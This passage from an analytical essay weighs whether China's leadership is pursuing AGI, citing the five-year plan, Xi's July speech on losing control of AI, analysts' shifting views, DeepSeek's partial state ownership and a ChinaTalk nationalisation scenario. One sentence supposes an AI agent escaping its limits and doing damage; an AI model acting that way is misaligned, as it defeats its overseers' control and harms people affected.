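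Zhu had persuaded two cities to pay for institutes, but he had not obtained a national programme. ChinaTalk observed in early 2025 that Xi spoke of "two bombs, one satellite" mobilisation in general terms but had not applied it to AGI. The five-year plan adopted a year later did not include such a mobilisation for AGI either.

This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's description of AGI as a "top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning. It fits Hannas and Chang's account better, because a state may sincerely want AGI and still refuse to rely entirely on one scientist's method. It fits Qian's account best, since lobbying is how scientists would push the idea upward.

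### Views after the five-year plan

The arguments by Hannas, Chang and Johnson, by Chan in his original essay, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, and in the ChinaTalk debate all predate March 2026. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues were still describing a nationwide move towards embodied AI as a path to AGI. Of the three readings, only Qian's starts from the plan's wording.

Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, said in DigiChina's 2025 forum, before the plan, that policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it was useful and reasonably safe. On March 24, 2026, after the plan, Costigan wrote that Beijing was "not on board with the race to AGI, however defined". These views are compatible, because a government can welcome AGI without racing to build it.

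Loke's view had changed little by the summer of 2026. After Xi's speech at the July conference in Shanghai, Loke concluded in a piece for Asia Society that Beijing rejected the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months would be decisive. Graylin reported that Chinese laboratories treat AGI as one long-term goal among several and define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". Most people in Silicon Valley would also consider a system that could do most human work to be AGI.

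Others thought that new Chinese models had proved the sceptics wrong. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai released GLM 5.2, an article in The Wire China said it was a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment meant China was "not AGI-pilled". The models show that Chinese companies are working close to the frontier, but they are weaker evidence about the state, because private companies built them.

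State and company are becoming harder to separate, however. Graylin reports that DeepSeek, whose founder has named AGI as its goal, is now partly state-owned, and that its valuation depends on expected state support. This stake may be a more important link between the state and AGI than BIGAI is, because people around the world use DeepSeek's models. But the third premise is no more certain here than it was for BIGAI, since central and local governments are seeking shares in many start-ups and have reasons to own part of a national champion whether or not they believe in AGI.

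In his July speech, Xi warned about losing control of AI, which might suggest a change in the leaders' expectations. Arcesati noted in DigiChina's forum on the conference that this was Xi's first known reference to that specific risk. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued in 2025 that nobody would worry about AI threatening human survival without believing in truly transformative AI. But an agent can escape its limits and do damage without being generally intelligent. Arcesati also thought it was still unclear whether Xi had the same risks in mind as international safety researchers.

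In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion from the same month, Jordan Schneider said that Chinese policy documents still treated AI as a normal technology, but that the government could change course quickly if a model frightened it. He and three colleagues discussed a scenario in which the state partly nationalises a leading laboratory and keeps its best model for government use. Irene Zhang, who wrote the scenario, thought it was a real possibility, while the other three each gave it a 15% chance. They were considering companies such as Moonshot, not public institutes for general AI.
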